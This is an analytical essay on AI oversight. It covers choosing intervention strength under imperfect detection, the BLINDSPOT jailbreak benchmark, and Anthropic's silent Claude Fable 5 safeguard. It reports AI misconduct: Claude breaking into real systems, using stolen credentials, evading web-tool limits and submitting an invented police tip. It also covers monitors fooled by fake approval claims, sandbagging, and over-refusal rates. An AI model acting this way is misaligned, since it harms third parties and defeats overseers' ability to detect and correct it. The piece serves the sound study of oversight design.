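Suppose the logs at two companies both show that managers override 1% of an AI agent's orders. The first company's manager checks the orders, finds most of them sensible, and can change or stop any of them immediately. The second company's manager can change an order by at most 5%, has to file a form to do it, and can't stop the agent. If a broken data feed doubles every order, the first manager can halt the agent within minutes, while the second can only reduce each doubled order by 5%.

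The minimal intervention principle supports overriding a system rarely when intervention is usually unnecessary, but it doesn't follow that the person should have little power to override. The forecasting and court studies show that many overrides are mistakes, which is a reason to discourage needless ones. But those studies covered systems working roughly as intended, so they can't show how much authority a person needs when a system fails badly.

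A company can discourage needless overrides without limiting what people can do in an emergency. It could require a reason for each adjustment, or show planners how often their past changes improved the forecast. A quota is riskier. If planners may adjust only 10% of forecasts, they will probably choose more carefully in an ordinary week, but they won't be able to correct the other 90% in a week when all the forecasts are wrong.

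The harm from a mistaken override also differs between the four powers. A needless pause delays some umbrellas, but a needless takeover may replace a good system with a tired person for a week. It therefore makes sense to ask for a reason before an adjustment or a takeover. If the system can stop safely, it makes sense to allow an emergency stop without one, and a company can ask for the explanation afterwards.

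A low override rate doesn't show whether people can still override the system effectively. The system may be reliable, the controls may be too awkward, or the reviewer may have stopped paying attention. To find out, a company can insert a known error without telling the reviewer, as happened to Anthropic's testers, and record whether the reviewer catches it. It can also test the stop button on a quiet day and have the manager place a week's orders by hand. A manager who last did this three years ago may still have the authority to take over but no longer know which suppliers to call.

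## Choosing how strongly to intervene when detection is imperfect

When a classifier flags an agent's action, the overseer has to choose how strongly to respond before knowing whether the flag is correct. A manager who doubts an order for 1,000 umbrellas is in the same position when deciding whether to query, reduce or cancel it. A strong response does more damage than a mild one if the flag is a false positive, but a mild response may let most of the harm through if the flag is right.

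### The argument for minimal intervention

The argument rests on five premises:

1. The system's own behavior is usually better than whatever would replace it.
2. Changing that behavior has costs, including unplanned side effects.
3. Harm comes from particular acts that an overseer can separate from the rest.
4. The overseer can detect those acts in time to stop them.
5. If the overseer misses one, somebody can repair the damage.

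If all five hold, the overseer should stop the harmful acts and leave everything else alone.

The studies of forecasters and judges support the assumption that a system's own behavior is usually better, but they covered systems working roughly as intended, not agents under attack. The benchmark *BLINDSPOT* exposes agents to users and planted text that try to make them break a policy. Mistral Large 3 carried out the forbidden action in 58% of these hostile runs, so replacing its behavior with a refusal would have been an improvement more often than not. The assumption is still a sensible default when there is no sign of trouble, but it should weaken as evidence of harm grows.

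The downsides of an intervention can be trivial. Someone who has given an agent an hour's work won't notice a one-second check, and some rewriting improves answers. But when an overseer handles millions of harmless requests, even a small downside occurs very often, and users who give up after a needless refusal may never report it.

A series of actions can cause harm even when each one looks acceptable by itself. Kekatos and colleagues describe an agent that plans medical evacuations. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft across. Each call would pass inspection on its own, but the manifest's free text now mentions ammunition, and an aircraft carrying ammunition is not allowed to display the marking. To catch this, a monitor has to keep a record of the marking, check the text and track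 the aircraft's position. In the researchers' tests, a shield that combined checks on place, timing and text stopped every attack with no observed false positives, while any one or two of these checks let a substantial share through. Refusing the final crossing was enough to prevent the violation, so the overseer had to monitor the whole sequence but only had to block one action.

Detection can also come too late. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that pause the model if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. An agent can do a lot in half an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check for models under evaluation. When a classifier detects a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet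 access, the check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay, but only for behavior that the classifier recognizes. An overseer that waits for more certainty may also have to intervene more harshly.

Repair is the least reliable of the five. In one of the cybersecurity tests that went wrong at Anthropic, a malicious software package from Claude was publicly available for about an hour. Fortune (2026) reported that it ended up on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner, and that Claude obtained and used that company's credentials. Deleting the package prevents new installations, and the company can change its passwords, but neither step reverses what Claude did with the credentials. Repair also can't start until somebody notices the damage, and none of the affected organizations had detected the intrusions before being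 notified. When an overseer estimates the harm an action would do, it can leave out harm that would be repaired, as long as somebody would know to repair it.

### A rule for choosing the response

These objections leave the overseer with quantities to estimate. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is harmful, and *L* the size of the harm if nobody intervenes. For each possible response, let *r* be the share of the harm that would remain, and *c* the cost of the response if the action was benign. The expected cost of a response is

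*pLr* + (1 − *p*)*c*

and the overseer should choose the response for which this is lowest.

Suppose an assistant proposes to email a customer file, and sending it to the wrong person would do 1,000 units of harm. A warning prevents 30% of that harm, a request for approval prevents 90%, and a block prevents all of it. The table shows the expected loss from each response at four probabilities of harm.

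| Response | *r* | *c* | *p* = 0.0005 | *p* = 0.005 | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 300.0 |
| Warn | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 15.0 | 210.7 |
| Ask for approval | 0.1 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 33.5 |
| Block | 0 | 30 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 21.0 |

Allowing the email is best at 0.0005, warning at 0.005, asking for approval at 0.02 and blocking at 0.3. The general condition for moving from a milder response (*r*₁, *c*₁) to a stronger one (*r*₂, *c*₂) is

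*p* / (1 − *p*) > (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / [*L*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)]

A stronger intervention is better than a weaker one when the odds of harm exceed the extra burden it imposes divided by the extra harm it prevents. Blocking imposes 25 more units of burden than asking for approval and prevents another 100 units of harm, so the odds must exceed one to four, a probability of 20%. Asking for approval is best between 0.66% and 20%, and a warning is best between 0.33% and 0.66%.

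The size of the harm matters as much as its probability, because the rule multiplies them. Blocking is best above a probability of 0.25% when *L* is 100,000, but above 96% when *L* is 10. Misjudging the harm by a factor of ten is as large a mistake as misjudging the probability by the same factor, and for rare disasters both estimates are mostly guesswork.

The assumption that an approver catches 90% of the harm is also generous. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would make *r* about 0.86. Asking for approval would then be more burdensome than a warning and prevent less harm, so it would never be the best choice. The threshold above which blocking is best would fall from 20% to 4%.

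The rule treats each action as if it were the last. Ray derives a version for choosing between allowing and blocking that includes what happens next. It recommends blocking when

*λp* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ *Γ*

Here *λ* is the weight on harm, *w* is the loss from blocking a compliant action, and *Γ* is the expected future loss after blocking an action minus that after allowing it. If *Γ* is zero, this matches the simpler rule. Suppose *p* is 5%, *λ* is 1,000 and *w* is 30. The left side is 50 − 28.5, or 21.5, which favors blocking. But if a blocked agent tends to look for a riskier route, and this raises *Γ* from zero to 25, blocking the single action is worse than allowing it. Stopping the whole task might be better than either.

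### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Even an accurate classifier's flags are mostly false positives if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it flags about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct.

The flag is still informative, because it raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 1%. Under the rule in the email example, that probability warrants asking for approval. Blocking every flagged request would lead to a loss of 3,010 units per 10,000 requests, almost all of it from blocking harmless ones. Allowing everything would lead to a loss of 1,000, so this excellent classifier with too strong a response is about three times worse than no classifier. Asking for approval reduces the loss to 609.

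A second classifier with the same accuracy and independent errors could justify a block, because a request that both flagged would have about a 50% chance of being harmful.

Serious incidents can be far rarer than 1 in 10,000. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but that search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and a fourth incident from January 2026 was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

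That is about one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The first stage looked for internet access, not misconduct, so most of its flags weren't exactly mistakes. An overseer may still be able to use such a weak signal to choose what to review later. Anthropic could review 9.2 million transcripts afterwards without disturbing anyone, but interrupting 9.2 million tasks on the same evidence would have been very hard to justify.

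### The frontier between false blocks and misses

Each rate of misses has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and these pairs of rates form a frontier. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to show which rules reach it. The best rule divides the probability of the available evidence if the action is harmful by its probability if the action is harmless, and blocks the action when this ratio is high enough. No rule or combination of classifiers can beat the frontier using the same information. Additional information can improve the frontier, but doesn't always.

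The best threshold depends on the response. Suppose the classifier's scores for harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that one threshold flags 1% of harmless requests and misses 1% of harmful ones, as in the previous example. The table gives the cost per 10,000 requests, one of them harmful, at this threshold and three higher ones. Each response has the same costs as before.

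| Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Cost of blocking every flagged request | Cost of asking for approval each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3,010 | 609 |
| 0.1% | 5.9% | 359 | 203 |
| 0.01% | 17.5% | 205 | 263 |
| 0.001% | 34.9% | 352 | 415 |

Of these thresholds, an overseer that can only block should pick the one that misses 17.5% of harmful requests. An overseer that asks for approval can tolerate more false positives, so it should pick the one that misses only 5.9%. If the overseer can also warn, and chooses among all four responses according to the probability of harm at each score, the cost falls to about 133. A milder response is therefore useful even to an overseer willing to block, because it can then block only the clearest cases.

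A classifier's ability to use the relevant information matters as much as its threshold. Ray took 123 tool calls and made two versions of each, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the action could only guess which version was unauthorized. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorized version as riskier about 97% of the time, a 3-billion-parameter model did so 56% of the time, and a smaller model did no better than chance.

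Ray also tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones, and set their thresholds using a method that limits the expected rate of misses. With a limit of 5%, every judge had to block everything because there were too few malicious examples. The method needs at least 19 to support that limit, even for a judge that makes no errors, and the half of the 35 used to set thresholds contained only 17 or 18. With a limit of 10%, one judge, Gemma 2 9B, missed 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of ordinary ones. An overseer that wants assurance about rare harms but has only a few examples of them will have to accept more false positives.

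Attackers can make detection less reliable. In another of Ray's tests, adding a short claim that an administrator had approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The chance of a miss also grows over a long task. If a gate has an independent 5% chance of missing each harmful action, an agent that attempts 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

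### BLINDSPOT's scale of interventions

*BLINDSPOT*, which a team from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM released in September 2026, offers a wider choice than allow, warn, ask and block. Its scale has nine interventions:

- allow the action
- warn about the safety concern
- check the applicable policy
- narrow the request to what the policy permits
- restore an earlier state, if the action is reversible
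- ask the user to clarify
- request approval
- block the action
- refer the decision to an authorized person

In one example, a user wants to send a confidential quarterly report to an outside consultant and falsely says that management has approved it. The benchmark can return to the moment before the agent shares the file, with the conversation and files unchanged, and try a different intervention. Blocking the action and requesting approval both prevent the leak, but requesting approval lets the task continue if a manager agrees, so it would count as the smaller safe intervention.

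The benchmark fully reruns some branches, but for others it checks the policy or only estimates the outcome. An estimate may leave out the user's next attempt. The paper reports no results for the nine interventions, so it is still unknown how often a warning or a narrower request would be enough. Its results show how well 13 models decide for themselves when to act and when to refuse. The table includes five of them.

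| Model | Forbidden action carried out in hostile runs | Permitted tasks completed | Permitted tasks needlessly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 94% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 72% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 97% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 84% | 16% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 61% | 33% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 suggest a trade-off, with Claude refusing more and breaking policy less. Mistral Large 3 did worse than both on every measure. More caution would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, so Mistral would need better judgment to reduce both.

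Small differences in these results don't mean much, because some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The last two figures for Llama 3.3 add up to 107%, although each run can have only one outcome under the benchmark's definitions. GPT-5.6 Sol is reported to have turned unsafe after an initial refusal in 4% of hostile runs, but to have been unsafe in only 2% of them overall. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is too large for such errors to explain.

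BLINDSPOT also provides evidence about when an overseer should intervene. In 16 unsafe runs that the researchers examined turn by turn, no violations came in the first four turns, and only half had come by turn 11. An overseer that estimated *p* only once, at the start, would have been too relaxed later. Refusals were often temporary. Mistral Large 3 later carried out the forbidden action in 60% of the runs where it first refused. A refusal shows that somebody has tried to get something forbidden, so the overseer should watch the rest of the conversation more closely.

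Detection also depends heavily on what the overseer can see. Judging runs only by the agent's final message missed 22% of the unsafe ones, while combining an AI judge with checks of what the agent's tools had done missed 3%. The researchers measured both against labels from their full procedure, which uses the same checks, so the 3% figure is probably too low.

### When one bad act is evidence about others

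In October 2026, Anthropic responded to a few minor incidents by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that one submission was an invented police tip. Anthropic suspended access even though it judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

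The suspension makes more sense if one bad act is evidence about the model's tendencies, and therefore about future acts and undetected ones. If each act is considered alone, it looks excessive, because the harm was small and the suspension also affected evaluations in which Claude had done nothing wrong.

A single harmful action can greatly raise the estimated probability of further harm. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is 90% likely to be sound, taking a harmful action once in 10,000 steps, and 10% likely to be reckless, taking one every 100 steps. The probability of harm at the next step is then 0.11%, and under the rule in the email example the overseer should allow the action. After one harmful action, the probability that the model is reckless rises from 10% to 92%, and the probability of harm at the next step rises to 0.92%. Under the same rule, every step now needs approval, even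 steps that look like the earlier harmless ones. The calculation doesn't depend on how much harm the first action did, so even a trivial incident can justify a broad response if it reveals a dangerous tendency.

The earlier break-ins provide some evidence of such a tendency. Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the target wasn't part of a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A simple misunderstanding would not explain that. But Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The break-ins are therefore better evidence about similar evaluations than about customer use, which is a reason to restrict evaluations first.

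Intervening during evaluations also does relatively little harm, since no customer loses a service. The main drawback is that a model may behave differently without a live connection, so a long suspension could leave Anthropic knowing less about the behavior that worried it.

A narrow override works when the overseer can describe what it needs to stop, and four quite different workarounds suggest that Anthropic couldn't yet do so. It could have blocked only link-shortening services or relied on its classifier for escape attempts, but a false tip typed into an ordinary web form might not resemble an escape attempt. If Anthropic learns to recognize such workarounds, or trains the tendency to use them out of the model, the same reasoning would favor restoring access. Companies do sometimes relax an override, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards.

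## Interventions hidden from users and the Claude Fable 5 case

An overseer has to decide whether to tell the user about an intervention, as well as how strong to make it. A silent intervention is an override hidden from the user it affects. The payment gate in an earlier example would have intervened silently if it had cut a $100 transfer to $50 and returned the usual confirmation. In June 2026 Anthropic built silent interventions into a public model. Its reason, which resembled the minimal intervention principle, was that an override can have a narrower target if users can't see it.

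### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three of its safeguards were visible to users. Classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered the flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice. In the launch post, Anthropic listed these three subjects and promised to inform users whenever the older model answered.

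The post left out a fourth subject, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the following day, points out. Anthropic described it only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. The fourth safeguard applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, the most advanced kind. Anthropic's examples were building the software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), connecting many computers to train one model, and designing chips for machine learning. For such requests:

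- Fable 5 would still answer, with no switch to another model.
- The safeguard would make the answer less effective by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors, or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a light form of retraining that adjusts only a small set of weights.
- Anthropic would not tell the user.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the reduced help with frontier models. The original text ruled out switching to a less capable model, but *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the safeguard as a quiet switch of that kind. The original text also did not mention inserting errors, although many critics called the policy sabotage.

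The estimate is very small as an average, but the rate within an affected organization could be much higher. If these organizations made up exactly 0.1% of the total and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their answers. If each sent ten times the average, it would have weakened about 3%.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop the companies most willing to break it.

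### The backlash and the reversal

Objections spread within hours, some of them to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, expected the policy to hold back people who use AI to study diseases such as cancer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it would strengthen the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

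Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model is "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without notifying him. He found the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter in this case too. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) believed this was the first intervention of its kind that Anthropic had announced.

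Anthropic backed down on Wednesday evening, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The company apologized, called the silent design "the wrong tradeoff", and issued a revised system card on June 11. In its apps, flagged requests about frontier development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Developers who connect their own programs to Claude would get a refusal with a reason, and could opt to have another model answer automatically.

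Anthropic kept the restriction and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also served national security, for example by keeping foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimize their chips. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category. Lambert praised the quick response but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

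### Why a silent override can be narrower

In the statement Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that making visible safeguards robust takes time, and that they have to be robust because people can probe them. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

The argument for hiding the safeguard is sound but incomplete. An attacker who sees a flag learns that the attempt failed and can use that to improve the next one. The provider therefore has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Anthropic warned of this when it made the safeguard visible.

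| | Silent version | Visible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer | Opus 4.8 answers, or the user gets a refusal |
| Notice to the user | None | Every time |
| Reach | About 0.03% of traffic, by Anthropic's estimate | Wider, but Anthropic gave no figure |
| Way to report a mistake | None in practice, since users can't identify one | A feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form |

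The silent version is the smaller intervention by most of the measures discussed earlier, because it overrides fewer requests and keeps the model the user chose. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi judged it the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements, based on the system's outputs alone, but still thought it unacceptable.

Hiding an intervention from users is worthwhile only if secrecy hampers the people Anthropic wants to stop, the hidden classifier is accurate, and secrecy does less harm than the extra false positives it avoids would.

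### Whether silence stops competitors

A slightly worse answer is harder to recognize than a notice, so silence probably makes a filter harder to defeat, though how much harder depends on the attacker. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader argued that a determined state or company would soon work out when Claude was holding back, while ordinary users would not. Another replied that this might be difficult for someone who had never seen the model's full ability in this area. Neither offered evidence, and Anthropic's explanation of the reversal included no test of the two designs against attackers.

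If the first reader is right, hiding the intervention mostly affects the wrong people. A large competitor can have its own experts check Claude's work, but a graduate student may believe a weak answer.

The essay also raises the question of why, if hiding a filter protects it, Anthropic used visible fallback for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful attacker could do more harm. One possible answer is that a wide filter is easier to justify when the harm is greater. Another is that a wide filter on machine learning would be especially unpopular because so many of Anthropic's customers work in the field. Anthropic's statement also mentions speed, and the company may not have had time to build a robust visible filter for a fourth subject before the launch. Lack of time would be as much a reason to delay the release or start with a wide filter as to hide a narrow one.

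### What the 0.03% figure leaves out

Anthropic's 0.03% estimate covers all the traffic the safeguard would affect, so it is not a false positive rate. If real attempts to build competing frontier models were much rarer than 0.03% of requests, most of the flags would be wrong. Anthropic said that the invisible design had very few false positives, but it published no false positive rate with that statement, and no rate of missed attempts.

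There were reasons to expect mistakes. The line between frontier development and other AI research is blurry, and much safety research falls close to it, including work on training models to behave well. Anthropic's visible filters were also making obvious errors. The day after the release, Understanding AI's reporter asked "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. A day later, Fable 5 answered it normally.

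The error in the protein example was visible, so anyone could report it and check whether Anthropic had fixed it. With a silent filter, a user can complain about a poor answer but can't tell that a false positive caused it. Anthropic could still review flagged requests, but its reviewers may not know enough about a specialist's project to recognize a mistake. Anthropic also has less reason to correct errors that customers can't see.

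For the same reason, a silent safeguard can grow without anybody outside the company noticing, so a promise to keep it narrow is worth less because outsiders can't check it. If Anthropic doubled the reach of a silent filter, some users would find the model slightly worse and might blame an update, whereas with a visible filter they would see twice as many notices. The essay raises this expansion as a risk, not as something Anthropic had done.

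Anthropic also didn't publish how much weaker the answers became, or what happened to harmless requests that resembled the targeted ones. Steering can considerably worsen responses to such requests. Canesse and colleagues, for instance, found that several methods made models refuse many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Refusals are easy to count, but a safeguard designed to make answers less effective while keeping them plausible is harder to test, because experts would have to compare answers to the same requests with and without it.

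### Research that relies on weakened answers

Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to program two methods of training a small model, to see which works better. A hidden classifier wrongly flags the second as frontier development, so Fable 5 writes a less efficient version of that method. The first method then performs better in the comparison, and the researcher publishes the result. The safeguard weakened only one answer, but other scientists may now abandon the second method even though it is actually the better one.

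If the fallback were visible, the researcher would know that different models had written the two programs. The researcher could then make the comparison fair again by having Opus 4.8 write both.

Hidden interventions can also distort tests of the model. According to Understanding AI, critics worried that the restrictions would prevent academic researchers from benchmarking Fable 5. Anthropic's own results show how notices help. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, scored 88.0% and 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. But 20.9% of Fable 5's runs hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% when it did all the tasks. A reader can therefore attribute at least part of the gap to the safeguards. If a safeguard had silently weakened Fable 5 in those runs, an outside tester would have concluded from the lower score that the model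 was less capable.

Hidden limits matter for safety as well as for science. Governments and independent evaluators need to know what a model can do at its best, and a hidden limit could lead them to underestimate it. A developer can avoid this by giving evaluators a version without the limit, but few academics would get such access.

### Doubt among unaffected users

The silent safeguard would have weakened few answers, but many more users had reason to wonder whether theirs were affected. Thezvi thinks the main flaw in Anthropic's reasoning is that hiding the intervention kept its direct effect small but made its total effect larger. Thezvi reports that friends who work on AI safety hesitated to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard.

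Their caution was reasonable. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers to difficult technical questions are poor for ordinary reasons, and every answer the safeguard weakens is poor too. If the safeguard affects a user's requests at the average rate of 0.03%, a poor answer has a 0.6% chance of having been deliberately weakened. For someone at an organization where it affects 3% of requests, the chance is 38%. Users don't know which group they are in.

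Thezvi compares a silent filter that affects 0.03% of requests with a visible one that affects 0.3%, and imagines that the silent one makes people worry about 3% of their requests. Out of a million requests, the visible filter then overrides 3,000. The silent one weakens 300 and casts doubt on 30,000. Let a fallback to Opus 4.8 cost the user 1 unit, and assume generously that a secretly weakened answer costs no more than that. If each doubtful answer costs *w*, silence is better only when

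300 + 30,000*w* < 3,000

which means *w* must be below 0.09. Doubt would have to be less than a tenth as burdensome as a fallback. Checking a long piece of code by hand would cost far more than that, while a moment's unease might cost almost nothing. If doubt reached only 0.3% of requests, *w* could be as high as 0.9.

These percentages are illustrative, and neither thezvi nor Anthropic measured how far the doubt spread. The public reaction is poor evidence, because people who post angrily about a policy may keep using the product as before. Still, more people probably worried about the safeguard than it would ever have affected, since thezvi saw many confident claims that the true rate was well above 0.03%.

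Most people also might not notice the difference in quality. One reader of the essay got a visible downgrade while asking Fable 5 to check and correct the mathematics in a published paper. The work was so good that the reader wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. The override was almost harmless for that user, which supports Anthropic's view that a fallback to Opus 4.8 is a mild measure. But it also suggests that users can't be expected to detect an override from the answer alone.

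### Deliberate sandbagging

Sandbagging means performing below one's ability while appearing to try. Anthropic treats sandbagging by a model as a fault and tests for it. In September 2026, it reported that monitoring had found no sandbagging or overtly malicious actions by Mythos 5.1, a later model. The June system card also lists ways a misaligned Claude could cause a catastrophe, including by undermining research inside other large AI developers. Thezvi notes the tension between this concern and a safeguard designed to make Claude less useful for such research.

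Anthropic could reply that these tests are meant to catch a model acting on its own goals, whereas here the company made the decision and disclosed the policy. The difference matters because a model that weakens its work when instructed to is still under its developer's control, and publishing the policy lets critics object to it, as the reversal showed.

But a user who asks for help and gets a deliberately poor answer can't tell whether the model or the company is responsible. This also makes real misalignment harder to find. If a lab reported that Claude's code for training models was suspiciously bad, Anthropic would first have to rule out its own safeguard, which the lab couldn't do.

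Thezvi also offers a partial defense, arguing that every AI company limits its models' output in ways users can't see, for instance by training them to avoid sexual or violent content, so the dispute is about degree. That is true of invisibility in general, but a chatbot that declines to write a violent scene doesn't usually pretend to have written the best one it can. Fable 5 would have presented a weakened answer as ordinary help, and whether Anthropic did this through training or an override would have made no difference to the user.

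### Effects on the model

Anthropic also examined how the silent safeguards affected Mythos 5 itself, as part of its research on model welfare (whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally). Early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and what the company calls apparent distress. Anthropic compared this behavior to "answer thrashing", a problem it had described in an earlier model. Its researchers then looked for signs of distress in the model's behavior and, using probes, in its activations. The launched version did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguards.

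Anthropic wanted to reduce one skill, but the prototypes also disrupted the model's reasoning, which was a side effect whatever one thinks about AI welfare. Later measurements suggest that Anthropic fixed the most visible part of this problem. They don't establish that the final version affected nothing else, because a model can reason badly without showing signs of distress.

Anthropic also interviewed Claude models about the safeguards after giving them relevant internal documents. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and the company considered the central ones resolved by launch. When Anthropic replaced the silent version with a fallback, Mythos 5 preferred the new version and showed no increase in apparent distress, but it still expressed some concerns. The fallback hands the request to another model, so Mythos 5 no longer has to work on it in an impaired state.

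Such preferences are weak evidence of what is good for the model. Mythos 5's answers may depend on the documents Anthropic chose to show it, and it repeatedly asked researchers to check its reports against its internal states. The essay quotes a conversation in which Fable 5 described silent degradation as more uncomfortable than refusal, because a refusal is honest. But Fable 5 had found articles about the policy through a web search, and these probably influenced its answer.

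### The visible safeguard in use

Anthropic's argument implied that a visible safeguard would have to be much less precise. The company's later experience suggests this problem may have been temporary. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, requests that could help build competing models still trigger a visible refusal, and harmless machine learning work can trigger one too. But as of September 2026, Anthropic counted this category among those with low volumes of false positives. The guide gives no number, and a low volume could still mean a high error rate if the classifier rarely flags anything. The guide also doesn't report how many forbidden requests get through.

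Anthropic now charges for refusals in this category, even when the model produces no output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. This makes probing more expensive without hiding the result. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 100,000 tokens would cost $1. That might deter a small group from making thousands of long attempts, but a rich company or a government could easily pay. Users also pay when the classifier flags their harmless requests by mistake.

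The other visible safeguards also improved. By September, the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, although it kept a wide safety margin and still blocked some harmless work. The biology filter remained too strict for professional research even after Anthropic loosened it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

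A developer can also lose customers over visible overrides. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of Anthropic's interventions. That might tempt a developer that considers only its sales to hide an override. But those users could count the refusals, send the affected work to another model and keep using Claude for the rest, whereas with a silent override they would have had to guess which work to move.

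## What users should be told about an override

Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5's silent safeguard existed, but not when it acted. Suppose the payment gate reduces a $100 rent payment to $50. The gate could disclose five things.

| Disclosure | What the user learns |
|---|---|
| Existence | A gate can change or block the assistant's transfers |
| Occurrence | The gate changed this transfer |
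| Change | The landlord got $50 instead of $100 |
| Reason | The daily cap is $500, and $450 had already gone out |
| Appeal | How to ask for a higher cap |

Telling users that an override occurred is probably the most useful of these. A user who knows that a gate changed a particular bank transfer can look up the amount, but one who knows only that the gate exists has to check every transfer. If the override rewrote an answer, the user has no separate record to check, so they also need to know what changed.

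### Image prompts and ChatGPT's routing

In February 2024, people who asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got racially diverse groups in Nazi-era uniforms. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google, told the Washington Post that Google might be adding diversity terms to users' prompts without showing them. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for a time. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests that clearly should not show a range.

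Adding such terms to a request for "a doctor" may do no harm, but a user who can't see them can't remove them when they are wrong. OpenAI also rewrote prompts for its image model DALL-E 3, but its programming interface returned the rewritten prompt with the picture, so developers could see the change.

OpenAI was less open about ChatGPT's safety routing. Its announcement on September 2, 2025 covered only conversations showing acute distress. According to lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an investigation published on September 27 used technical data about the app's activity to show that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley of OpenAI confirmed the routing the next day. The Decoder pointed out that his statement covered sensitive and emotional topics in general, a much wider category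 than acute distress.

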